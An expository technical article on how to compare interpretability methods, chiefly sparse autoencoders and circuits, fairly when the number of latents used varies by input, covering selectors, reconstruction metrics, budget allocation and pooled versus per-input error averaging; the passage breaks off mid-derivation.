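# Comparing interpretability methods fairly when explanation size varies by input

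## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and explanation budgets

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes and how it arrives at its outputs. Large language models are hard to interpret in large part because they hold so many numbers, thousands for each word they read at each of their many layers. A full list of these numbers would explain nothing, so interpretability methods produce something shorter. Some list the few dozen learned patterns present in the network at one moment. Others pick out a small set of the network's connections or mark the input words that mattered most.

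An explanation's budget is the number of parts (patterns, connections, words or bits) that it may use or does use. Explanations with larger budgets usually match the network more closely but take longer to read, so a comparison of two methods has to account for size. This is easy enough when each method uses the same number of parts on every input. Many methods now use more parts on some inputs than on others, which makes it much less clear what a fair comparison would be. The problem is easiest to see in sparse autoencoders, because their parts are simple to count.

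### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, that vector has 768 entries. Researchers can read activations at several places within a layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, uses three: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both outputs are added.

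A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into a list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

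Training determines the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $M$ entries to zero. Each entry belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. A latent is active on a given input if its entry is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The $M$ columns make up the dictionary.

Researchers hope that each latent will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or tokens that begin with the letter S. Many papers therefore call latents "features". McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" also refers to the concepts that the language model itself supposedly represents, and the two may not coincide.

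The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to about a million latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Only a small number of latents are nonzero on any one token, and these are the explanation of that token's activation.

### Measuring size and reconstruction quality

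L0 is the number of latents active on one input, written $\|f(x)\|_0$. Mean L0 is its average over a dataset, $\mathbb{E}_x\|f(x)\|_0$. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses the bare symbol $L_0$ for the mean number of active latents per token. The distinction matters a good deal unless the autoencoder uses the same number of latents on every input.

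For quality, the basic quantity is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Raw squared error depends on how large a model's activations happen to be, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation $\bar{x}$. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

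A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the name FVE, while McDougall and colleagues report the ratio itself as "fraction of variance unexplained". *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator. Variance ignores any constant offset, so an autoencoder whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would score 1 under that formula, but less under the one above.

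A reconstruction can be close in distance and still lose whatever the language model needed. The loss-recovered score tests for this by putting $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and watching its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, give the formula as

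$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation replaced by zeros. Take a model with a loss of 3.0 that rises to 10.0 when the activation is zeroed and to 3.2 with the reconstruction. The score is 6.8 out of 7.0, or 97%.

Even a poor reconstruction can score well on this measure, because the baseline of zeroing the residual stream damages the model so severely. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers skip the baseline and report the increase in loss, $H^{*} - H_{\text{orig}}$.

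### Selectors

Training for low squared error alone would favour using as many latents as possible, so their number has to be limited. The selector is the rule that determines which latents stay active, and four selectors are in common use. In the table, $z = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's output before selection (the "pre-activations"), and $H$ is a step function equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones.

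| Selector | Value of latent $i$ | What limits the number in training | Latents per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | $\max(0, z_i)$ | a penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$ added to the squared error | varies |
| TopK | $z_i$ if among the $k$ largest for that input, otherwise 0 | the choice of $k$ | fixed at $k$ |
| BatchTopK | $z_i$ if among the $n \times k$ largest in a batch of $n$ inputs, otherwise 0 | the choice of $k$ | varies |
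| JumpReLU | $z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i)$ | a penalty $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$ added to the squared error | varies |

The ReLU version is the oldest of these in work on language models. Its L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the active latents because their number, which is the quantity of interest, provides no gradient for training. The penalty causes shrinkage, pulling every active latent toward zero, including those that should be large, which makes the reconstruction worse.

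A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and trains on squared error alone, keeping only the $k$ largest pre-activations. Every token therefore gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or the end of a difficult sentence. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, calling it "likely suboptimal", and write that ideally they would constrain the average L0 instead.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) pools the budget over a batch. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, the autoencoder keeps the 131,072 largest pre-activations across the batch. A token's active latents therefore depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is awkward after training. The trained autoencoder instead uses a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. The total number of active latents in a batch can then also vary. In one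 of the paper's autoencoders, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Pre-activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the thresholds with a direct penalty on L0, using an approximate gradient to handle the step function. Their derivation shows that training stops moving a threshold when, averaged over the inputs on which that latent sits exactly at its threshold, switching it off would raise the squared error by the penalty weight $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ acts as the minimum reduction in error required of each active latent, and an input on which more latents meet that minimum gets more of them.

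Suppose one token has pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and another has 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. ReLU leaves all eight active. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK with the same $k$ keeps the four largest of the eight, which gives three latents to the first token and one to the second. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the same four.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes other, newer rules for setting the number of active features for each input. One of them uses a learned estimate of the input's complexity.

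### Circuits

Latents describe what a model represents at one location. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say carries out some behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is the flow of information from one node to another. Circuit size is the number of edges or nodes in the circuit.

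To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting those activations so that they carry no information about the task. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many inputs, or the values the model computes on a similar input with a different right answer. Faithfulness is how closely what remains reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

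$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a score for the behaviour, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. In a much-studied task Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". There $m$ is how far the model favours the right name over the wrong one. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated one.

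The score depends on more than the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can change the score substantially. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which the worse of two equal-sized circuits gets the better score.

Circuits can also have SAE latents as their nodes, and the budget may then vary by input unintentionally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds such circuits by keeping a fixed percentage of the latents that receive an importance score on each example. The number of latents that receive a score ranges from about 10,700 to 31,100 across examples, so a 1% circuit has between 107 and 311 latents.

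### The sparsity–fidelity curve

Researchers usually weigh a sparse autoencoder's explanation size against its reconstruction quality with a sparsity–fidelity curve. They choose a selector and a dictionary size, then train several autoencoders that differ only in sparsity, which they vary by changing $k$ or $\lambda$. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for mean L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Each autoencoder becomes one point, with mean L0 on the horizontal axis and FVE, loss recovered or the increase in loss on the vertical. A line through the points is the curve for that selector.

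Readers of the plot compare the selectors' curves at the same mean L0. A selector wins the comparison if its reconstruction is better at every mean L0. Often the result depends on the mean L0 chosen. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps between selectors below a mean L0 of 100 but, leaving aside the two weakest, little difference from 100 to 500. The best attainable points form the Pareto frontier, where improving reconstruction requires raising mean L0. Penalty-trained autoencoders rarely have exactly the desired mean L0, so Gao and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring points to compare them with TopK at the same value.

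Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder, but it is still the standard first result in papers that propose a new autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed each of their points from 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each point summarizes roughly two million values of L0.

### Two methods with the same mean L0

Suppose method A uses 32 latents on every token, as a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ would, while method B uses 8 latents on half of the tokens and 56 on the rest. Since $(8 + 56)/2 = 32$, both methods have a mean L0 of 32 and the same position on the horizontal axis. If their FVE is also equal, they are plotted at the same point.

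If sparse autoencoder A uses 32 latents on every token, and B uses 8 on half the tokens and 56 on the other half, both have a mean L0 of 32, but their explanations differ in length on every token. B may well be the better method. Half the tokens might carry so little information that 8 latents cover them, which frees 24 on each for tokens that need more. Or B might be using 56 latents where 32 would have done as well, for reasons unrelated to what those tokens contain. Mean L0 is the same either way, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

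Reporting more than the mean helps somewhat. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its metrics. Percentiles of L0 across tokens would distinguish A from B, but they would not distinguish B from a method that used 56 latents where B uses 8 and 8 where B uses 56.

Whether A and B count as equally sparse also depends on the penalty used in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an L0 penalty, which averages $32\lambda$ per token for both. McDougall and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders with a quadratic penalty around a target $L^{\star}$, equal to $\lambda\,(2/L^{\star})\,(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^{\star})^2$. With a target of 32, this penalty is zero for A and $36\lambda$ per token for B, which is 24 latents away from the target on every token.

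## The case for comparing methods at equal average budgets

Most papers that compare sparse autoencoders would treat methods A and B above as equally sparse and prefer the one with lower reconstruction error. The argument is that methods with the same mean L0 produce the same total amount of explanation. Over a dataset of $N$ tokens, an autoencoder with a mean L0 of 32 activates $32N$ latents, however unevenly they are spread across tokens, so someone reading every explanation would read $32N$ latents with either method. If B has lower error, it achieves this with the same total number of latents, and forcing it to use 32 on every token would only make its reconstructions worse.

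Comparing methods at equal average budgets assumes that a latent takes as much effort to read on a token with 56 active latents as on a token with 8. That seems reasonable as a first approximation. If so, dividing the budget unevenly makes sense whenever some inputs need fewer latents than others.

### Inputs that need fewer latents

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives the example of handwritten digits. An image of a "1" probably takes fewer numbers to reconstruct than an image of an "8", so an autoencoder should be able to vary the size of its explanation to suit the image.

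In language models, the usual example is the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. Because nothing precedes it, the model computes the same activation for it every time. A single latent could in principle reproduce that activation, but a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ still activates 32 latents.

A fixed count can also waste latents in less obvious ways. On a few tokens, language models produce massive activations, in which a handful of entries are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 64$ on several models. In GPT-2, where tokens with massive activations make up 1.4% of the text, an average of 63.1 of the 64 latents used on these tokens pointed at least slightly along the direction in which the model's activations vary most, compared with 2.9 on other tokens. One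 latent could have represented that direction exactly. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction from the autoencoder's input and added it back at the end, the squared error in the rest of these massive activations fell from 247 to 106, so the latents could clearly have been put to better use.

Letting the count vary does not fix this problem. One symptom is that the latents with the largest effect on the model change from one training run to the next, because each run covers the dominant direction with a different set of latents. For GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents in a TopK autoencoder reappeared in another run. With BatchTopK, which lets the count vary, only 17.5% did.

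### Sparsity as an allocation problem

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, formalizes the case for uneven budgets as an allocation problem. Given a batch of $n$ tokens and a dictionary of latents, a token and a latent match if the latent is active on that token. The task is to choose at most $K$ matches across the whole batch so that reconstruction error is as low as possible. Ayonrinde compares this to a university that can award a limited number of degrees, where a student may take several subjects and a subject may admit many students.

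Write $S_{t,i} = 1$ if latent $i$ is active on token $t$ and $S_{t,i} = 0$ if it is not. Three selectors then differ only in the constraint they place on $S$:

| Selector | Constraint | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | $\sum_i S_{t,i} = k$ for every token $t$ | every token gets $k$ latents |
| Feature Choice | $\sum_t S_{t,i} = m_i$ for every latent $i$ | latent $i$ gets $m_i$ tokens |
| Mutual Choice | $\sum_{t,i} S_{t,i} = K$ | only the total matters |

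With $K = nk$, Mutual Choice permits every allocation that TopK permits. The best Mutual Choice allocation therefore cannot have more error than the best TopK allocation, and it will have less unless giving every token exactly $k$ latents happens to be best. The most direct argument for comparing methods at equal averages is that TopK solves the same problem as Mutual Choice with an added restriction, and the effort of reading latents gives no reason for that restriction.

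Mutual Choice is nearly the same method as BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at about the same time. Feature Choice is less familiar. In the earlier example, four latents had pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one token and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on the other, and BatchTopK assigned three latents to the first token and one to the second. If Feature Choice allows each latent one token, all four go to the first token and none to the second, because every latent has a larger pre-activation on the first.

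Feature Choice is meant to keep every latent in use. Large autoencoders often contain many dead latents, which are never active, and giving each latent a quota prevents this. Equal quotas work badly because some latents represent much more common things than others. Ayonrinde found that in autoencoders released by OpenAI, a latent's frequency falls with its rank $i$ roughly as $1/(i + \beta)^{\alpha}$, much as word frequencies do in English. He set the quotas $m_i$ to follow this curve. Equal quotas recovered over 10% less of the model's loss than these did.

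### Ranking by pre-activation

Searching for the best allocation is infeasible because a batch of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 12,288 latents have about 50 million possible matches. All of these selectors therefore assume that the matches with the largest pre-activations are probably the most important, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. This lets them choose matches by sorting the pre-activations.

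Some algebra shows when the heuristic is right. Suppose the reconstruction so far leaves an error vector $e$. Adding a latent with value $f$ and direction $d$, where $d$ has length 1, changes the squared error to

$$\|e - f d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d) + f^2$$

If the encoder has set $f$ to its best value, $e \cdot d$, the squared error falls by exactly $f^2$. A latent with a value of 4 then reduces the squared error sixteen times as much as a latent with a value of 1. If all the directions were at right angles, each latent would remove its own $f^2$ regardless of which others were active, and keeping the largest values in the batch would give the best allocation.

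Real dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Ayonrinde argues informally that this does little harm, because a few dozen active latents in a space of hundreds of dimensions will rarely cancel each other out. That is probably true of most tokens, but the latents that Delisle and Tan found clustered along one direction are an exception. Their components outside that direction can cancel, so a large value for one of them is a poor measure of how much it adds.

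Ayonrinde also concedes that a small pre-activation may sometimes carry information critical in its context, and that latents may differ in natural scale. One cutoff for the whole dictionary would then be too strict for some latents and too lenient for others. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that JumpReLU autoencoders performed better than BatchTopK autoencoders at high L0, and suggested that the separate thresholds were one reason. Ranking across the batch also favours tokens with large activations, unless researchers first rescale all activations to the same length, as Ayonrinde did.

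### The best division of a fixed total

The heuristic is a way of choosing matches in practice. What the ideal allocation looks like is a separate matter, and it has a simple answer. Let $E_t(k_t)$ be the error that remains on token $t$ when it has $k_t$ well-chosen latents. The aim is to minimize

$$\sum_t E_t(k_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t k_t = K$$

For simplicity, treat $k_t$ as a continuous quantity. The benefit of giving token $t$ slightly more is $-E_t'(k_t)$. If this benefit is larger on one token than on another, moving a little of the budget from the second to the first lowers the total error. So at the optimum no such move can help, and

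$$-E_t'(k_t) = \lambda \quad \text{for every token that has any latents}$$

Total error is lowest when one more latent would reduce error equally on every input. This holds as long as each further latent on a token helps less than the one before. It can fail when two latents are useful only together.

The $\lambda$ here corresponds to the penalty weight in JumpReLU training, which sets the minimum amount by which each active latent must reduce the error. JumpReLU and BatchTopK address the same problem, but with JumpReLU researchers fix this minimum and find out afterwards how many latents meet it, while with BatchTopK they fix the total number of active latents, which determines the cutoff.

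Suppose token A's error is $1 \times 2^{-k}$ and token B's is $16 \times 2^{-k}$, so that each latent halves whatever error is left, and the total budget is 8. An equal split gives each token four latents:

$$\frac{1}{16} + \frac{16}{16} = 1.0625$$

Almost all of this error is on token B. For these curves the benefit of another latent is proportional to the remaining error, so the optimum is where the two errors are equal. Setting $2^{-k_A} = 16 \times 2^{-(8 - k_A)}$ gives $k_A = 2$ and $k_B = 6$:

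$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{16}{64} = 0.5$$

One more latent would now save 0.125 on either token. Moving one latent in either direction raises the total to 0.625.

Giving out the eight latents one at a time, always to the token with more error, leads to the same answer. Token B gets the first four, which reduce its error from 16 to 1. The two tokens then have equal error and split the remaining four latents.

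The uneven split cuts total error by more than half with the same total number of latents, though token A's own error rises. Matching that result with equal counts would take a much larger budget, since even five latents each, or ten in all, leave an error of 0.53. Comparing the two allocations only at equal counts per token would hide this improvement. Its size depends on how much the tokens differ. If A and B had identical error curves, four latents each would be the best split, and TopK would be at no disadvantage.

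### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, two groups tested whether real activations differ enough for this to matter. The practice of comparing fixed and variable selectors at the same average budget comes from their experiments.

Ayonrinde trained autoencoders with Mutual Choice on the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, then trained some of them further with Feature Choice. The dictionaries were 4 to 32 times as wide as the activations, with about 0.8% of latents active. Both kinds of autoencoder recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK at the same sparsity. The Feature Choice autoencoders had no dead latents at any size, but their quotas more or less guarantee this. The improvement in loss is better evidence for variable budgets, though it may not come from the allocation alone, because Mutual Choice training also included a loss term that revives rarely used latents.

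Bussmann and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, because their BatchTopK and TopK autoencoders used the same auxiliary loss. They trained on a billion tokens of web text, using layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They tried four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 and a single size of 16,384 on Gemma, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. They measured squared error divided by a baseline, and the increase in the language model's loss.

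| Comparison | Squared error | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK and TopK, GPT-2 | BatchTopK better at every $k$ | BatchTopK better at every $k$ |
| BatchTopK and TopK, Gemma | BatchTopK better at every $k$ | BatchTopK better at every $k$ |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, GPT-2 | BatchTopK better at every $k$ | BatchTopK better at every $k$ |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, Gemma | BatchTopK better at every $k$ | BatchTopK better only at $k = 16$ |

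Only the comparison with TopK bears on the allocation argument, since BatchTopK and JumpReLU both let the count vary by input. The GPT-2 rows are for a dictionary of 12,288; at $k = 32$, BatchTopK also did better at most dictionary sizes. An equal budget does not settle which measure of quality to use. In the last row, for Gemma at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, BatchTopK rebuilt the activations more closely, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions.

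Bussmann and colleagues also checked that BatchTopK was varying the number of active latents between tokens. They plotted a histogram of active latents per token, which is the source of the range from one to more than 80 mentioned earlier. Most tokens fall in a broad hump, but there is a separate peak at the far left, which they attribute to beginning-of-sequence tokens. Ayonrinde also found two peaks and gave the same explanation for the lower one. In Ayonrinde's results, the beginning-of-sequence token had about 10 active latents, fewer than other tokens but still more than the one it should need.

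The peak shows the mechanism working as intended, but it cannot explain much of BatchTopK's advantage. In a sequence of the maximum length of 128 tokens, cutting the first token from 32 latents to one frees 31 latents for the other 127, about a quarter of a latent each. Most of the benefit must come from differences among ordinary tokens, which the histogram does not identify. It is likewise an open question which differences between inputs matter for AdaptiveK and SoftSAE, two later selectors that set a count for each input.

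### Target L0 and measured L0

TopK and BatchTopK let researchers choose the budget in advance. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK partly because this makes models simpler to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, sets the L0 of its BatchTopK autoencoders through $k$, without tuning. With BatchTopK, however, $k$ is a target, and the actual L0 can differ from it.

After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide ranking, so the average is no longer guaranteed to be $k$. A batch with many strong pre-activations will have more than $nk$ values above the threshold, and a weaker batch will have fewer. These differences may not cancel out on average, because the number of values above a cutoff does not change in proportion to the cutoff. The average could be even further from $k$ if the evaluation text differs from the training text.

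*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports similar thresholds across three runs on each of two language models. For autoencoders trained with $k = 32$, the thresholds ranged from 0.783 to 0.787 on one model and from 0.741 to 0.743 on the other. The choice of conversion can also matter. *MetaSAEs* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each latent so that it is active about as often as it was under BatchTopK.

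In practice the gap seems small. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with $k = 64$ on eight models and measured a mean L0 of 63.04 to 65.25 for BatchTopK and 63.37 to 64.00 for TopK. TopK can fall short of $k$ because some implementations, such as that of Gao and colleagues, set any negative value among the $k$ largest to zero. ReLU autoencoders, which have no $k$ and need a calibrated penalty, were further off, at 58 to 63.

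A gap of one latent can still matter when the methods are close. Delisle and Tan's modified autoencoder, which handles the dominant direction separately, used 64 latents plus one extra number for that direction, while the standard version used 64 latents. When they retrained the modified version with $k = 63$ to remove this advantage, it kept 99.4% of its improvement on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 75.3% on GPT-2 and 67.5% on Gemma-2-2B. The extra number therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent benefit on Gemma.

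The remedy is to plot measured L0 instead of the target. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for five kinds of autoencoder, each trained at seven targets from 15 to 45. Researchers can also change the budget after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) tested autoencoders at L0 values not used in their training and found that BatchTopK reconstructions kept improving between 128 and 512 latents, probably because the number of latents per token already varied widely during training. It also introduces HierarchicalTopK, which trains one autoencoder to work at any budget up to 128. With such a method, researchers could match another method's measured L0 without retraining.

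### How researchers match budgets

Most selectors do not allow budgets to be matched exactly, so researchers have to match them approximately. Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly between neighbouring autoencoders, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The original JumpReLU paper instead chose the trained autoencoder closest to each desired L0. Bussmann and colleagues criticized this because the paper directly compared autoencoders with significantly different sparsity.

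Picking the nearest available autoencoder was still in use in November 2026, with more attention to the mismatch. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight kinds of autoencoder on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. They wanted to know which kind made illegal moves easiest to detect. With each kind's default settings, mean L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so any difference in detection could have been due to sparsity. To reduce this problem they

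1. trained or downloaded many autoencoders of each kind, at a range of sparsities;
2. found the best-scoring one of each kind, using four standard measures;
3. averaged the L0 of those eight, which gave a shared target of 219.16;
4. replaced each of the eight with whichever autoencoder of its kind was nearest the target in $\log L_0$, regardless of its score.

On a logarithmic scale, half the target and twice the target are equally far from it. The eight chosen autoencoders had mean L0 values from 183.79 to 260.13, so the largest budget was 1.42 times the smallest, compared with about 56 times under the default settings. This match is still much coarser than the one-latent difference that mattered on Gemma. Matching sparsity also did not make the autoencoders equally good. Cao and colleagues scored how well each one's labelled latents could rebuild the board state, and the scores ran from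 0.464 to 0.938.

Sometimes budgets that were meant to match end up unequal. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer that models the medical histories of about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank. They compared the autoencoders with four simpler ways of getting a sparse description, such as keeping only the hidden-state entries above a threshold. They set the budgets of these simpler methods to match an earlier version of the autoencoders, then retrained one autoencoder without updating those budgets. The final autoencoders averaged 18.3 active units, against about 14 for the simpler methods. Antal and colleagues write that the comparisons "do not establish superiority at equal sparsity".

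How much the budget gap matters depends on the size of the difference in results. The autoencoders left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, and the best alternative left 7.5%. A 31% larger budget is unlikely to account for that difference. For comparison, Delisle and Tan found that doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 in GPT-2 reduced the unexplained variance by only about a fifth. But Antal and colleagues also tested how well short rules about a patient's record could predict when a unit would be active. On that test the thresholded hidden-state entries scored slightly higher, with a median of 0.751 against 0.699. With budgets this far apart, a difference of that size could easily change or disappear in a matched comparison.

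## The case for comparing how budgets are distributed over inputs

People who use a sparse autoencoder usually want to know what a model did on a particular piece of text. They read the explanations of a few activations, not those for the other two million tokens in the evaluation set. A mean L0 of 32 barely limits how many active latents they will find. Since L0 cannot be negative, at most half of all tokens have 64 or more active latents, and at most a tenth have 320 or more. Any one token could still have any number, including zero.

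The number of latents used on a given input can be far from the average. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained two BatchTopK autoencoders with $k = 80$ on the language model Qwen3-8B, one standard and one with an encoder largely insensitive to the size of an activation. Both had an FVE of about 0.77. But on the tokens that activated latents found only in the modified autoencoder, the standard one used 328 latents per token and the modified one used 122, both well above the average of 80.

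In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) accept that BatchTopK improves average reconstruction, but warn of an "activation lottery" in which rare latents with large values crowd out more informative latents with smaller values. If they are right, average reconstruction can improve while explanations get worse on many inputs.

### Two ways to average the unexplained share

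The two-token example from the previous section shows how this can happen. In it, each latent halves a token's error, which starts at 1 for A and 16 for B, and total error is lowest with two latents for A and six for B. Dividing each token's error by the error it would have with no latents gives its unexplained share:

| Split | Token A | Token B | Mean of the two shares | Total error / total starting error |
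| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four each | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Two and six | 25% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 2.9% |

Under the uneven split, token A's explanation leaves out four times as much of the activation, so someone who reads only that explanation is much worse off. The mean unexplained share more than doubles, even though the total error falls by more than half.

The last two columns disagree because they weight the tokens differently. Let $v_t = \|x_t - \bar{x}\|_2^2$ be the squared distance of token $t$'s activation from the average activation, and let $u_t = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 / v_t$ be its unexplained share. The two averages are

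$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t v_t} = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,u_t}{\sum_t v_t} \qquad\qquad \text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t u_t$$

FVE as defined earlier is one minus the pooled version, in which token B counts sixteen times as much as token A. In the per-input version the two tokens count equally, which also changes the best way to divide a fixed budget. Minimizing the per-input average requires $-E_t'(k_t)/v_t$, rather than $-E_t'(k_t)$, to be the same on every token that has any latents. In this example each token gets four latents, as it would under TopK. So whether the fixed or the variable method scores better depends on the normalization.

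Both versions are in use. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the pooled version. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) averages a separate ratio for each input and describes the result as "independent of the norm of the activations". Papers that score circuits must also choose whether to average before or after dividing.

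The pooled weights can be extremely uneven. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but only 3% when they left out the first position of each sequence. Pooled FVE on this model therefore depends mostly on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the first token of each sequence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the weights are uneven across directions instead of tokens. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on it left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, but still explained 99.96% of the total variance, because only about 0.1% of it lay outside that direction.

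Per-input averages have problems too. If an activation is very close to the average one, $v_t$ is tiny, so even a small error gives a very large ratio. The averages also give a comma as much weight as the word that determines the answer. One reason to prefer them anyway is that most modern transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, as Naihin and Stambler point out. A large activation therefore does not necessarily matter more than a small one.

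Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by rescaling every activation to the same length before training. Ayonrinde did this, and so does *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Rescaling makes the $v_t$ closer to equal, so the two averages should usually be closer too. Dividing the whole dataset by a single constant, as Lieberum and colleagues did, leaves the relative weights unchanged.

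### The cost of reading uneven explanations

Comparing methods at equal average explanation size assumes that every latent takes the same effort to read. That assumption fails if a reader has to read the latents on a token together.

The latents that Delisle and Tan found clustered along the dominant direction are one such case, because their components in other directions can cancel. To see why deleting one of these latents harms the model so much, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of its contribution outside the dominant direction. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from deleting a whole latent, which suggests that most of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation. Someone interpreting such a latent on its own would misjudge what it does.

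Suppose, then, that the cost of reading an explanation is the number of pairs of active latents. A token with $L$ active latents has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs. If $L$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across tokens, then $\mathbb{E}[L^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$, and the mean cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\right] = \frac{\mu^2 - \mu + \sigma^2}{2}$$

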